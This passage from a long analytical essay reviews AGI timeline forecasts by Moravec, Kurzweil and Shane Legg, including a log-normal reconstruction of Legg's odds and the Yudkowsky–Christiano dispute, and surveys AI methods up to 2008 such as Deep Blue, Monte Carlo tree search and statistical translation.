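| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | before 2030 | about 2025 |

The 2004 entries come from *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), which describes how Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that did over 10 trillion operations a second. It cost about $6 million, a record low for that speed, or roughly $600,000 per trillion operations a second. The 1976 forecast was therefore more than fifteen years too early, and the 1988 forecast for supercomputers was somewhat too cautious.

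The later dates rest on graphics cards. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, which sold for $699 in 2017, had a peak speed of about 11 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). The RTX 5090 of 2025 reached about 105 trillion for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Moravec had complete general-purpose computers in mind, and a card's peak speed at simple arithmetic is a generous measure of its computing power. Even so, these were good forecasts for twenty or thirty years ahead.

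A forecaster at the end of 2008 could check only the first two rows, but had good reason to trust the price curve. There was less reason to trust the estimate of how much computing a mind needs. Moravec had put it at 1 trillion operations a second in 1974 and a hundred times that by 1998. Supercomputers had also passed 10 trillion without producing anything like AGI. Moravec's explanation was that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people could do the work for less. This was sensible economic reasoning, but it meant that nobody could test his main claim until the hardware became cheap.

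In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 *Scientific American* article, Moravec also predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with mental abilities somewhat like a lizard's, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In 2008, two years before that date, nobody sold anything like this. But the best desktop computers already ran at roughly 50,000 MIPS, about enough to match the brain of a rat by the figures in his *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. The hardware had arrived on time without the robots, which is evidence that software could lag well behind.

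### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Anyone who ties intelligence to computing power has to explain why AI progressed so slowly while computers improved so quickly. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but Moravec argued that AI researchers hardly benefited. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he wrote that they used $10 million machines in the 1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computing, so a researcher's computer stayed near 1 MIPS, which he considered roughly insect-level.

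If he was right, the failures of those decades were hardly evidence against the compute-driven view, since anyone who thinks a mind needs 100 million MIPS would expect researchers with 1 MIPS to fail. But people who think AI still needs several deep ideas would also expect those failures, so the failures barely favor either view.

The 1990s are more informative. Researchers' computers finally got faster, and machines began to read varied typefaces, transcribe speech and drive long distances. Moravec also noticed that programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors at about 10 MIPS and became trainable past 100 MIPS. By 1998, the best of them learned everything from examples. This pattern is more likely if computing power drives progress, though researchers also had more data and better methods by then.

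In the peer commentary, ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson asked why, if hardware drives progress, one shouldn't fire most AI researchers and give their computers to the rest. He also suspected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples. Many researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields seemed to need fast computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought the main thing lacking was knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect faster machines to help with that.

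Moravec replied that concentrating all the equipment in 1% of laboratories would have given them a hundredfold boost, worth about seven years of progress, but the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that a tenth of the money split among a hundredth of the researchers would still give each of them more. By Moravec's logic, this should still have sped up progress.

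Moravec then built a small model in which each of 1,000 researchers costs $100,000 a year and has a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. He assumed that AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. The computers are then fast enough in year 20. If the funders fire half the researchers and double the computing power of the rest, the computers are fast enough in year 19. If only ten researchers remain, each with a $10 million supercomputer, the computers are fast enough in year 14.

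But he did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in fourteen years. Many discoveries depend on luck, he wrote, and getting lucky requires enough attempts. Hanson replied that the model should also include a formula for how successful trials depend on both computers and people. Without a limit on how many people could usefully work at once, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap.

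Moravec's answer to the funding question is convincing, since an exponential trend soon overtakes anything that pooled money can buy. But it means giving up the simplest version of his thesis. If AI also needs many attempts by many people, the price of computers gives roughly the earliest plausible date, and the actual date depends on how quickly those people succeed. He came close to accepting this when he called computing power the "pacing factor" under current circumstances and agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines.

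### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil made a similar argument to a much larger audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, he estimated that matching all the brain's regions would take 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's 1998 figure. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had already reached 100 trillion, and he expected that $1,000 would buy 10 quadrillion by around 2020.

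That date was too early. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card released in 2020, had a peak speed of about 30 trillion FLOPS, less than 1/300 of the predicted figure. Moravec's forecast was better partly because he set a lower requirement for computing power and allowed more time to reach it.

Kurzweil expected a machine to pass a Turing test, in which it has to converse well enough for a judge to take it for a person, by 2029. He dated the "Singularity", when technical change becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning from the book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's purchases then add at least

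(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations a second,

which is his figure for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10^26, so a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much as all those brains.

The multiplication is correct, but the total measures computing capacity, which even idle computers have, rather than intelligence. Somebody also has to write or train the software, as Kurzweil knew. In his 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he expected the hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030. In a timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche, he likewise predicted that computers would simulate a whole brain in 2025 and match the range and subtlety of human intelligence in 2030.

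### Where the algorithms would come from

A price curve contains no design for a mind, so both men needed some other reason to think that a design would turn up.

Kurzweil relied on neuroscience. He said that the resolution of brain scanning was roughly doubling every year, and that scanners could already show individual connections between neurons and show them firing. He expected researchers to turn these observations into mathematical models and learn the principles of human intelligence from them. He thought the date of human-level AI depended on hardware, but he also expected people to understand the brain's methods first, which puts him closer to Yudkowsky than their reputations suggest.

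Kurzweil's argument for the software was weaker than his argument for the hardware. Decades of price data supported his hardware projections, but sharper brain scans would produce an AI only if researchers could work out what the circuits were computing, and an image of a circuit does not show that by itself.

Moravec relied on trial and error. He reasoned that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including all the failures, and that engineers could search faster and copy some of nature's answers. He wanted companies to develop robots in stages that loosely followed the evolution of vertebrates, with each generation useful enough to pay for the next. This makes an incremental route plausible, but he did not estimate what each engineering experiment would cost, so the 10^18 figure doesn't show whether the search was feasible.

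Włodzisław Duch, another of the 1998 commentators, was surprised at so much emphasis on speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and in his view not much came of it. He wrote that speed and a suitable structure were both necessary. Moravec answered that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, while AI researchers had been short of computing power by a factor of a hundred million. That is a good reason to expect AI to fail on slow machines, but it doesn't show that more speed would be enough.

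Moravec foresaw how important learning would become. In 1998 he expected factories to train robots on large sets of examples, perhaps using supercomputers a thousand times more powerful than anything a robot could carry, and then copy the results into every robot. This is close to how companies now produce AI systems. But in the same year he told Sandberg that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much better than neural networks for robots. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese report on a recent interview with him, he thinks AI is broadly on schedule, but admitted that he had expected modular programs with hand-coded abilities and had not foreseen networks that develop abilities from data.

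Moravec's retina calculation also estimates only the computing needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more in total. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the writer Gwern (2026) calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate", but asks whether Moravec would now replace the retina estimate with one based on training, data or the efficiency of algorithms. Shane Legg, who used the same hardware trends before 2009, had a more definite idea of the learning methods that might exploit them.

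### Did Moravec predict AGI for 2010?

Yudkowsky attacked this kind of forecast in an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). Its main target was a recent forecast by the funder Open Philanthropy, but it opens in 1988 with a fictional Moravec, who predicts strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts" because he expects supercomputers to match the brain's computing power by then.

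Yudkowsky objects that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind needs given that knowledge. Forecasters have a graph for the first but almost no information about the other two. He adds that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. A machine uses computation differently from a brain, just as it uses electricity differently.

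The objection about missing information is sound, and Hanson had made part of it in 1998. The comparison with electricity is weaker. Extra computing power improves many existing methods and lets researchers run larger programs and more experiments, while using more electricity to do the same computation doesn't improve a program.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to the historical charge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called it uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted the sentence from *Mind Children* with the two prices, which gives dates for hardware, and took Moravec to mean that AI would transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who works on AI forecasts, skimmed the book and found a forecast that a personal computer would have human-equivalent computing power in 40 years, or 2028, and a suggestion that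 machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years. Gwern argued, mainly from the 1998 paper, that Moravec thought research could begin in earnest only once hardware was cheap.

Moravec's writing supports them on the main point. His 2010 date was for a $10 million supercomputer, and he wrote in 2004 that he had decided in the mid-1980s that AI researchers were unlikely to get one. In 1998 he wrote that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable". Yudkowsky's dialogue treats the date for the machine as a date for an artificial mind. A footnote also says that supercomputers reached 10 trillion operations a second in 2008, but Moravec had reported several that exceeded that speed by the early 2000s. In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have improved his argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing his earlier prediction become less likely.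 But Moravec's 1988 book already contained the 40-year forecast.

Gwern's defence goes a little too far, because Moravec did predict when AI itself would arrive, and his dates varied. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded by Elon University, he said that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. In 1998 he told a commentator that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020". A year later he told readers of *Scientific American* to expect a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

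Yudkowsky could have found a better example in the 1970s. Moravec wrote in his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the millionfold gap could close in ten years and that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade". He was wrong about the price of the hardware, and nobody had the necessary software.

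## Shane Legg's forecast: computing power plus learning algorithms

Shane Legg had much the same information as Yudkowsky in 2008 and a stronger professional reason to bet on theory. He had worked for four years under Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, and finished his doctoral thesis on AIXI that June. According to The Lecture List, a directory of public talks, he then won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

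Legg also knew Yudkowsky's work. In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), he called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on safe and beneficial AI, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The Institute listed a text by Hutter among its core readings. Yet Legg expected AGI to arrive in about 2025 and to come from learning algorithms running on very fast computers.

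### What Legg had published by the end of 2008

Legg gave no date for AGI in the thesis. He argued only that nobody could rule out its arrival in the foreseeable future, and that even a small chance was a reason to prepare. He considered three routes: scaling down a theory such as AIXI, simulating the brain, and artificial evolution.

He was cautious about his own field. Breakthroughs in theory are rare and unpredictable, he wrote, so there was little anyone could do to estimate their likelihood. He also knew how far the theory was from practice. One algorithm in the thesis, which grew out of efforts to scale down AIXI, improves on *temporal difference learning*, a way for a program to learn how much reward to expect. When the program moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects its earlier estimate V(s):

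V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here γ makes distant rewards count for less, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of each correction. Researchers usually tune α by hand. Hutter and Legg derived a formula that sets it automatically, and the formula generally did better than hand-tuning. But in their last test, the program only had to cross a windy grid of 70 squares.

Legg wrote more about the brain, and his best evidence concerned the neocortex, the outer sheet responsible for most human seeing, speaking and planning. It has almost the same six layers everywhere, although its regions do very different jobs. In people born blind, areas that normally process vision help with reading Braille. Researchers had also rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to a region that normally handles sound, and this region learned to process them. Legg inferred that the whole neocortex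 may use a single learning mechanism, with each region adapting to the data it receives.

The ferret results are better evidence for a short learning rule than the size of the genome or the comparison with chimpanzees, because they concern how a mind acquires its abilities. If evolution had designed a special circuit for vision, a region meant for hearing should have handled vision poorly. The results came out in 2000, so anyone forecasting in 2008 could have used them, but they do not show how soon a programmer could find such a rule.

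Legg estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying its 10^14 connections by about 100 signals a second, which gives 10^16 operations a second, the same as Kurzweil's figure. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 ran at 10^15 FLOPS, and engineers were already designing machines ten times faster. Legg wrote that if his estimate was a hundred times too low, a fast enough computer would be ten years away. Yudkowsky thought a desktop of the day could probably run a human-level mind.

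Legg was already reviewing his predictions annually on his blog, and he wrote in 2009 that for ten years his date for roughly human-level AGI had been 2025. EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023) traces his forecast to the influence of Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so the two men's forecasts weren't independent evidence that AGI would arrive in the 2020s.

Legg also gave a forecast in Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, conducted after he wrote the thesis and apparently before 2010. He expected a boom in AI around 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s. He thought recurrent neural networks, whose feedback connections let them handle sequences, were "ripe for a revolution". This is the clearest sign that he was betting on neural networks at about the time Yudkowsky was rejecting them, but the interview may date from 2009.

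### The December 2009 post

Legg gave the fullest account of his reasoning in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), a blog post written a year after the cut-off. Some of its evidence was new to him. He was by then working among neuroscientists at University College London, and he wrote that a year of exposure to their field had helped clarify his thinking.

Legg began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years. He predicted that they would reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020, and thought they were heading for 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, because it would let them search for algorithms faster and use less efficient ones. McCarthy could have accepted this emphasis on algorithms, and Moravec could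 have agreed with the reasons for wanting more power.

Legg also noticed that graphics cards suited neural networks. He had recently read a paper in which they trained large deep belief networks, a type of many-layered neural network, about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. When a reader pointed out that the brain runs on only 30 watts, Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. A core running at a tenth of the speed would then use a hundredth of the power, so 100 such cores would use as much power as one fast core and do ten times the work. He added that graphics cards were moving toward many slower cores, and that the brain, with its huge number of slow neurons, had gone much further.

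Legg's design for AGI had two main parts. One was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Neuroscientists had found that the brain uses a form of temporal difference learning, and leading experts told him that they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked. He argued that each such hint greatly narrows the search for a working design.

The other part was something to do the job of the cortex, which he called "the really tough nut to crack". He did not expect neuroscientists to help much with it for at least five years, but he guessed that machine learning researchers would produce a substitute within ten, from deep belief networks or several similar methods. He described it as a powerful hierarchical temporal generative model, a layered system that learns the structure of sequences well enough to produce new ones.

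In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, the blogger Al Fin (2009) objected that human intelligence is not algorithmic. AGI researchers would therefore lack a solid template, he argued, and would need longer than Legg thought. Al Fin accepted that machines might find their own algorithmic path, so the objection was about timing. It was a fair warning against using the brain as a blueprint, but it gave little reason to prefer any particular later date.

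### The odds he gave

Legg gave a probability distribution rather than a date, as most forecasters of the time did, which makes him much easier to judge than Yudkowsky. He thought the most likely year for AGI (the mode) was about 2025. His mean was later, at 2028, because he thought AGI might well come in the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

These numbers almost fit together. In a post of December 2011, Legg described his forecast as a *log-normal* distribution with the same mode and mean. This is a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, and the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that bell curve, then

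mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

The mode is 15 years after 2010 and the mean is 18. Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median wait is then about 16.9 years, so the probability reaches 50% near the start of 2027. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 9.5 to 30 years, or from 2019 to 2040.

Legg's range was therefore somewhat narrow at the top. The log-normal curve leaves about an 11% chance that AGI arrives after 2036, whereas a 90% range with equal chances on either side would leave 5%. He seems to have been unsure about the late dates. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. The curve reaches 90% about thirteen years earlier, yet he wrote in December 2011 that his prediction had not changed.

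### Shulman's challenge

In the comments on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, doubted that most people with ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience comparable to Legg's would name dates similar to his. If they would not, Shulman argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could be 90% confident.

Legg answered that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and thought about what the neuroscience meant for AGI. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted this was quite likely a selection effect. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He added that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which Legg considered shaky and unlikely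 to help, but conceded that he had not seen much of it.

Shulman had the stronger argument. People who study both brain-inspired AI and exponential hardware trends probably chose those subjects because they find them promising, so their agreement is weak evidence. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, cited his own October 2008 estimate, which matched Legg's to the year, but two people can easily agree if both start from the same price curves.

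Taking the disagreement seriously would have widened the range considerably. Suppose Legg had been 70% sure that his general approach was sound, and that his range had a 90% chance of being right if it was and a 30% chance if it was not. His overall confidence should then have been

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, or 72%.

This is an objection to Legg's confidence rather than his central date. Shulman gave no argument that AGI would come later than 2028, and Legg could not tell from Tenenbaum's disagreement alone whether to make his forecast earlier or later.

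### A proto-AGI by 2019

In his December 2011 post, Legg added a shorter-term prediction. Within eight years, he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all essentially learned rather than programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019, developers had trained separate networks to do each of these things, but nobody had combined them all. The closest match was Gato, a single network released in 2022 by DeepMind, a company Legg had co-founded. Gato could caption pictures, hold a simple conversation, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did not process sound, and it usually needed extra training before it could do a new task. Even if Gato counts, the prediction missed its date by more than two years. But Legg foresaw, as Moravec had not, that one system would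 learn such different abilities without programmers writing a module for each.

Legg was less accurate about the order in which abilities would arrive. In the 2011 interview, he said human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and transfer what it learned between them. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games, but it learned each game separately. Language models learned a much wider range of skills from text.

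### What he got right

Legg made several other predictions that people can now check, some of them in a talk in London on 31 October 2009. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that Legg expected many groups to be working on brain-like AGI by the early 2020s, with the most promising getting access to the largest supercomputers. He warned that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

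| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer at about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 | 4.4 × 10^17 in 2020; 10^18 in 2022 |
| Desktop computers at 10^15 FLOPS by the early 2020s | About 10^14 on a top graphics card in 2025, though much more in low-precision arithmetic |
| A learned substitute for the cortex by about 2019 | Transformers in 2017 and the language model GPT-2 in 2019, but not from the methods he listed |
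| No practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s | Correct |

Legg's hardware forecasts were a little optimistic but good enough for his purpose. He was less accurate when he wrote that computing power would stop being the issue. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The supercomputer he predicted for 2020 would have had to run continuously for almost eight months to perform that many. Like Moravec, he had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind but not the total computation needed to train one.

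Gwern, writing after large neural networks had succeeded, credited Legg as the only person to be right about the prospects and timing of deep learning (neural networks with many layers). But he thought that about half of Legg's confidence came from the neuroscience of the 2000s, which had held up poorly as a basis for the forecast. DeepMind set out to combine brain-inspired modules with reinforcement learning, and Gwern noted that researchers have since forgotten or abandoned most of that work. The transformer draws even less on biology than most network designs do.

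This is largely fair. Developers do use reinforcement learning to train today's models, but it was already in AI textbooks, and the discoveries about the brain mainly confirmed that it was worth using. The neuroscience was more useful as evidence of what is possible. The rewired ferrets gave Legg good reason to believe that one general learning method could produce many abilities, though the experiments didn't show what that method was.

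Legg has since stressed a different part of his early work. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview, he said that large language models fit the framework of his thesis very well. Like the ideal predictor inside AIXI, they are extremely good at predicting sequences. In his view, this already solves much of the problem, and developers can build powerful agents by adding search and rewards.

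Legg suggested in his thesis that a breakthrough might come from finding an elegant algorithm that predicts many kinds of sequences efficiently, but he offered this as one possibility among many and said that nobody could estimate its chances. In 2009 he put much more weight on the brain, which he still uses as a guide. He told Patel that language models lacked anything like the hippocampus, which lets people remember a specific event after a single experience, and that fixing this would probably take a change of design and not just more scale.

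### The 2028 date in late 2026

Legg has hardly moved his date, but he now defines the target more carefully. In a December 2025 interview, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Full AGI is closer to what most people in the 2008 debate had in mind, and he expects it in the early to mid-2030s, still within his original range.

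By keeping the same date for so long, Legg has become more optimistic than his 2009 forecast alone would justify. Under the log-normal curve from that forecast, if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, it would have only about a 34% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because much of the remaining probability lies in later years. Legg puts the chance at 50%, and the progress of language models is a good reason for the increase.

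The year he thought most likely has passed without general agreement that anybody has built AGI. He predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did, which also makes his forecast harder to refute. He proposed a reasonable test to Patel, in which the machine takes a very broad set of cognitive tests and, if it passes, people search for ordinary tasks that it still fails. If they try hard and find none, it is an AGI.

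Other current forecasts are close to Legg's. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. Hassabis and Legg founded the company together, so Hassabis's forecast is not independent support for Legg's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and the general public and forecasters with excellent records on world events had expected much slower progress. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that had been too optimistic, but only slightly. On this evidence 2028 remains plausible, and AGI could arrive several years later and still fall within the range Legg gave in 2009.

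## What AI research had shown by the end of 2008

By the end of 2008, almost every approach to AI, including neural networks, had produced good published results, but nothing close to AGI.

### Chess and Go

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the positions it reached with an *evaluation function*, and picked the move that left it best off if the opponent also played well. It examined about 200 million positions a second, using 30 linked computers, each with 16 chips that its team had designed specifically for chess.

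Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, wrote that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle became a thousand times faster. Belle, a champion chess computer of the early 1980s, examined about 160,000 positions a second. By 1988 Hsu and his colleagues had built the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, which searched around 700,000 positions a second. Deep Blue was more than 1,200 times faster than Belle.

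Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human knowledge. The team tried to build in every consideration that chess books recommend, plus corrections for the known weaknesses of chess computers. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, they redesigned the chips and increased the evaluation function's features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. They also made the machine faster, so the victory doesn't show how much each change contributed.

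Go resisted this method. A player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which researchers introduced in 2006, manages without one. To judge a move, the program plays the rest of the game many times with largely random moves and counts how often it wins. It then spends more of its time on the moves that look promising. One common rule is to try next the move with the highest value of

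w/n + c √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is how many of those games it won, N is the number of games it has played from this position, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose it has played 1,000 games and c is 0.5. Move A has won 495 games out of 900, and move B has won 50 out of 100. A scores about 0.59 and B about 0.63, so the program tries B next, because it knows less about B. A faster computer can play more games in the same time, which makes the estimates better.

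The French program MoGo showed how quickly this method improved. According to the leaflet *Supercomputer beats Go pro* (2008), MoGo began as a master's project in 2006 and won a gold medal at the Computer Olympiad in July 2007. In March 2008 it became the first program to beat a professional on a small 9×9 board. That August, in Portland, Oregon, it beat the professional Myungwan Kim on the full 19×19 board, running on 800 processor cores of a Dutch supercomputer at nearly 15 trillion floating-point operations per second.

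Kim had given MoGo a nine-stone handicap, so it had nine stones on the board before his first move. The best programs were therefore still much weaker than professionals. PR Newswire reported that Kim had also been stronger in three fast games two days earlier. Another program, Crazy Stone, soon beat a professional with an eight-stone handicap.

Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008) reprinted an account by a spectator, Bob Hearn, who wrote that the computer's win shocked most of the audience and that human superiority might not last long if Moore's law continued. But faster hardware only partly explained the win. Monte Carlo tree search was a new idea, and *The Computational Intelligence of MoGo Revealed in Taiwan's Computer Go Tournaments* describes a program that also used expert rules and values drawn from databases.

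### Learning from more data

Speech recognition had moved from hand-written rules to statistics well before 2008, a history that the AI researcher Richard Sutton later used in his argument for general methods. Given a recorded sound A, a statistical system chooses the words W that maximise

P(W) × P(A | W).

The first factor is how probable the words are, which the system estimates from a large collection of text. The second is how probable the sound would be if somebody had said those words, which it estimates from recordings. "Two" and "too" sound the same, for example, so only the first factor can tell them apart. In Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), Franz Och, who worked on translation at Google, said speech researchers knew by the 1990s that it was easier to give a learning algorithm many recordings than to write down all the rules of speech.

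Banko and Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker. Before trying to invent a better algorithm, they measured how existing ones performed with much more training text, in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principle" and "principal". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so it didn't need to be labeled by hand. This let them collect a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem.

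In tests, four simple learning methods all kept improving as the training text grew to a billion words, with accuracy rising by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold. One was a perceptron, the single-layer neural network of 1957, and another used only the word before and the word after. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, and accuracy at choosing between "among" and "between" rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Combining several methods by vote helped when there was little text, but with the largest collections the vote was less accurate than the best single method.

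Banko and Brill suggested that researchers should reconsider how much effort they spent on algorithms rather than on collecting data. But when they let ten classifiers label new text and trained on the cases where all ten agreed, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2% before falling to 95.9%, below its starting point, as they added more. More text helped reliably only if the labels were right, and for most problems somebody would have to pay for correct labels. A later paper, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words were not enough to estimate reliably how common some individual words are.

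Machine translation gave more impressive evidence. A statistical translator uses the same formula as a speech recogniser, with a foreign sentence in place of the sound. NIST (2005), the US standards agency, tested translation systems on 100 Arabic and 100 Chinese news articles. It scored them with *BLEU*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in human translations. Google came first in both languages, with 0.513 for Arabic and 0.353 for Chinese. Systran, an older company known for translating with hand-written rules, scored 0.108 and 0.147.

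In MIT Technology Review's *Repetez en anglais, s'il vous plait*, the translation researcher Kevin Knight suggested that Google might have had an edge because it had many computers and access to the whole Internet. The computers may have helped, but web text can't explain Google's lead in the main track, where the rules allowed only text from one shared collection. In a separate track that allowed any public data, Google's Arabic score was 0.514, almost the same as in the main track.

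Still, Google had good evidence that more text helped. Och (2005), in *Statistical Machine Translation*, reported that scores for translating Arabic into English rose as the team enlarged the English text from which the system learned which sentences are probable. Each doubling, from 75 million words to 18 billion, added about half a point on a scale of 0 to 100. Doubling the text that people had translated between the two languages added 2.5 points, but such text was much scarcer.

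Adding 219 billion words of web text raised the BLEU score to about 53. Och estimated that human translators would score 63, but he warned that BLEU could not rank translations of human quality. On some tests, machines beat the estimated human score with translations that were plainly worse than human ones. When Google put its Arabic system online, *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) told users that the system handled news better than novels and that they probably shouldn't try poetry.

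The largest experiment came a year later, when Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained on up to 2 trillion words and punctuation marks. Their "language models" were tables of how often short sequences of words occur, with up to 300 billion entries, unlike the neural networks that now go by that name. They used a cruder formula than usual, which they called "Stupid Backoff". If a sequence appears in the data, its score is how often the last word follows the earlier ones. Otherwise, the program drops the first word, tries again, and multiplies the result by 0.4.

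Suppose "green potatoes fly" never occurs, but "potatoes" occurs 1,000 times and "fly" follows it three times. The score for "fly" is then 0.4 × 3/1,000, or 0.0012. The scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't proper probabilities. But the method needed little enough computation to use on huge collections of text, and its results approached those of the best standard formula as the data grew.

In March 2009, just after the cut-off, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Pereira, 2009) summarised an article that Pereira had written with two Google colleagues. They urged researchers to stop acting as if their goal were to write extremely elegant theories, and instead to accept complexity and use data.

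### Methods with a theory behind them

Other successes of the period were more encouraging to anyone who wanted to build AI from theory. Judea Pearl, whose work on causality was Yudkowsky's example of a single insight, had developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s. A Bayesian network records which variables depend directly on which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. A full table for 30 yes-or-no variables would need more than a billion numbers, but a network in which each variable depends directly on at most three others needs no more than 240.

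*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) gives the example of a house that suddenly jumps. The cause might be an earthquake or a truck hitting the house, both rare events with odds of about 22,000 to 1 against each. Once the house has jumped, an earthquake becomes a serious possibility, but if we then learn that a truck hit the house, an earthquake becomes very unlikely again. This follows from the mathematics of probability, so nobody has to write a special rule for it. Researchers had used the same mathematics in practical systems such as Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases.

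*Kernel methods* also had a clear mathematical basis. The best known, the *support vector machine*, looks for the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin. The perceptron could not learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on, because no straight boundary separates those cases from the others. A straight boundary does work if the program can also use the product of the inputs, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

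A kernel lets a program use such products without calculating them all. For two images x and y, the kernel

K(x, y) = (x · y)²

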